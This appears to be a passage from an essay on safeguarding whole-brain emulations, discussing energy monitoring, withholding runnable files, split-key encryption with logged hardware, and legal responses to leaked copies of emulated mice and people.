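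Energy monitoring could still catch some of the worst abuse. On a given machine, electricity use is roughly proportional to the subjective time the emulations experience, so running a million mice would take far more power than running one. But an electricity meter can't show what a computer is calculating. Someone could hide thousands of emulations among the ordinary work of a large data centre, and a single emulated mouse on a home computer might use no more power than a video game.

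It is easier to stop runnable files from getting out than to control them afterwards. Butlin and Lappas recommend that organisations share what they learn but generally withhold the full technical details of any system they believe to be conscious. That conflicts with neuroscience practice, where teams publish brain maps for anyone to use. If a team published an emulated mouse this way, anyone could put it into a video game, as programmers did with the latest fly map. Laboratories could instead let outside scientists submit experiments to a secure host, which would run the approved ones and return only the results. Those scientists could then check the findings without a copy of the emulation.

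Sandberg suggests encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware as safeguards, in a passage that Chomanski quotes. A laboratory could encrypt the emulation and divide the key among itself, the committee and an independent trustee, so that any two of them had to agree before the emulation could run. The hardware would combine the parts without revealing the whole key, and would log every run. The committee would control whether an experiment could start, instead of learning about it from a report.

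Chomanski replies that imperfect people would run this system too. Dividing the key partly meets this objection, because an unauthorised run would require two dishonest parties. A divided key gives no protection if the hardware has a flaw or someone has already taken an unencrypted copy. A laboratory that still has the brain slices could also scan them again, so the slices would need the same security as the file.

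Once an unencrypted copy leaks, the authorities can only look for it and punish whoever runs it. Legislators could make it a crime to possess a runnable emulation without a licence, so that prosecutors would not have to prove what its owner did with it. Police could search for known files by their digital fingerprints, but changing a single byte would change the fingerprint, and encryption would hide the file's contents. A laboratory can reduce the danger from an emulated mouse by erasing every runnable file when a study ends. It can't do that to an emulated woman who wants to go on living, so her file would need protection for as long as it existed.
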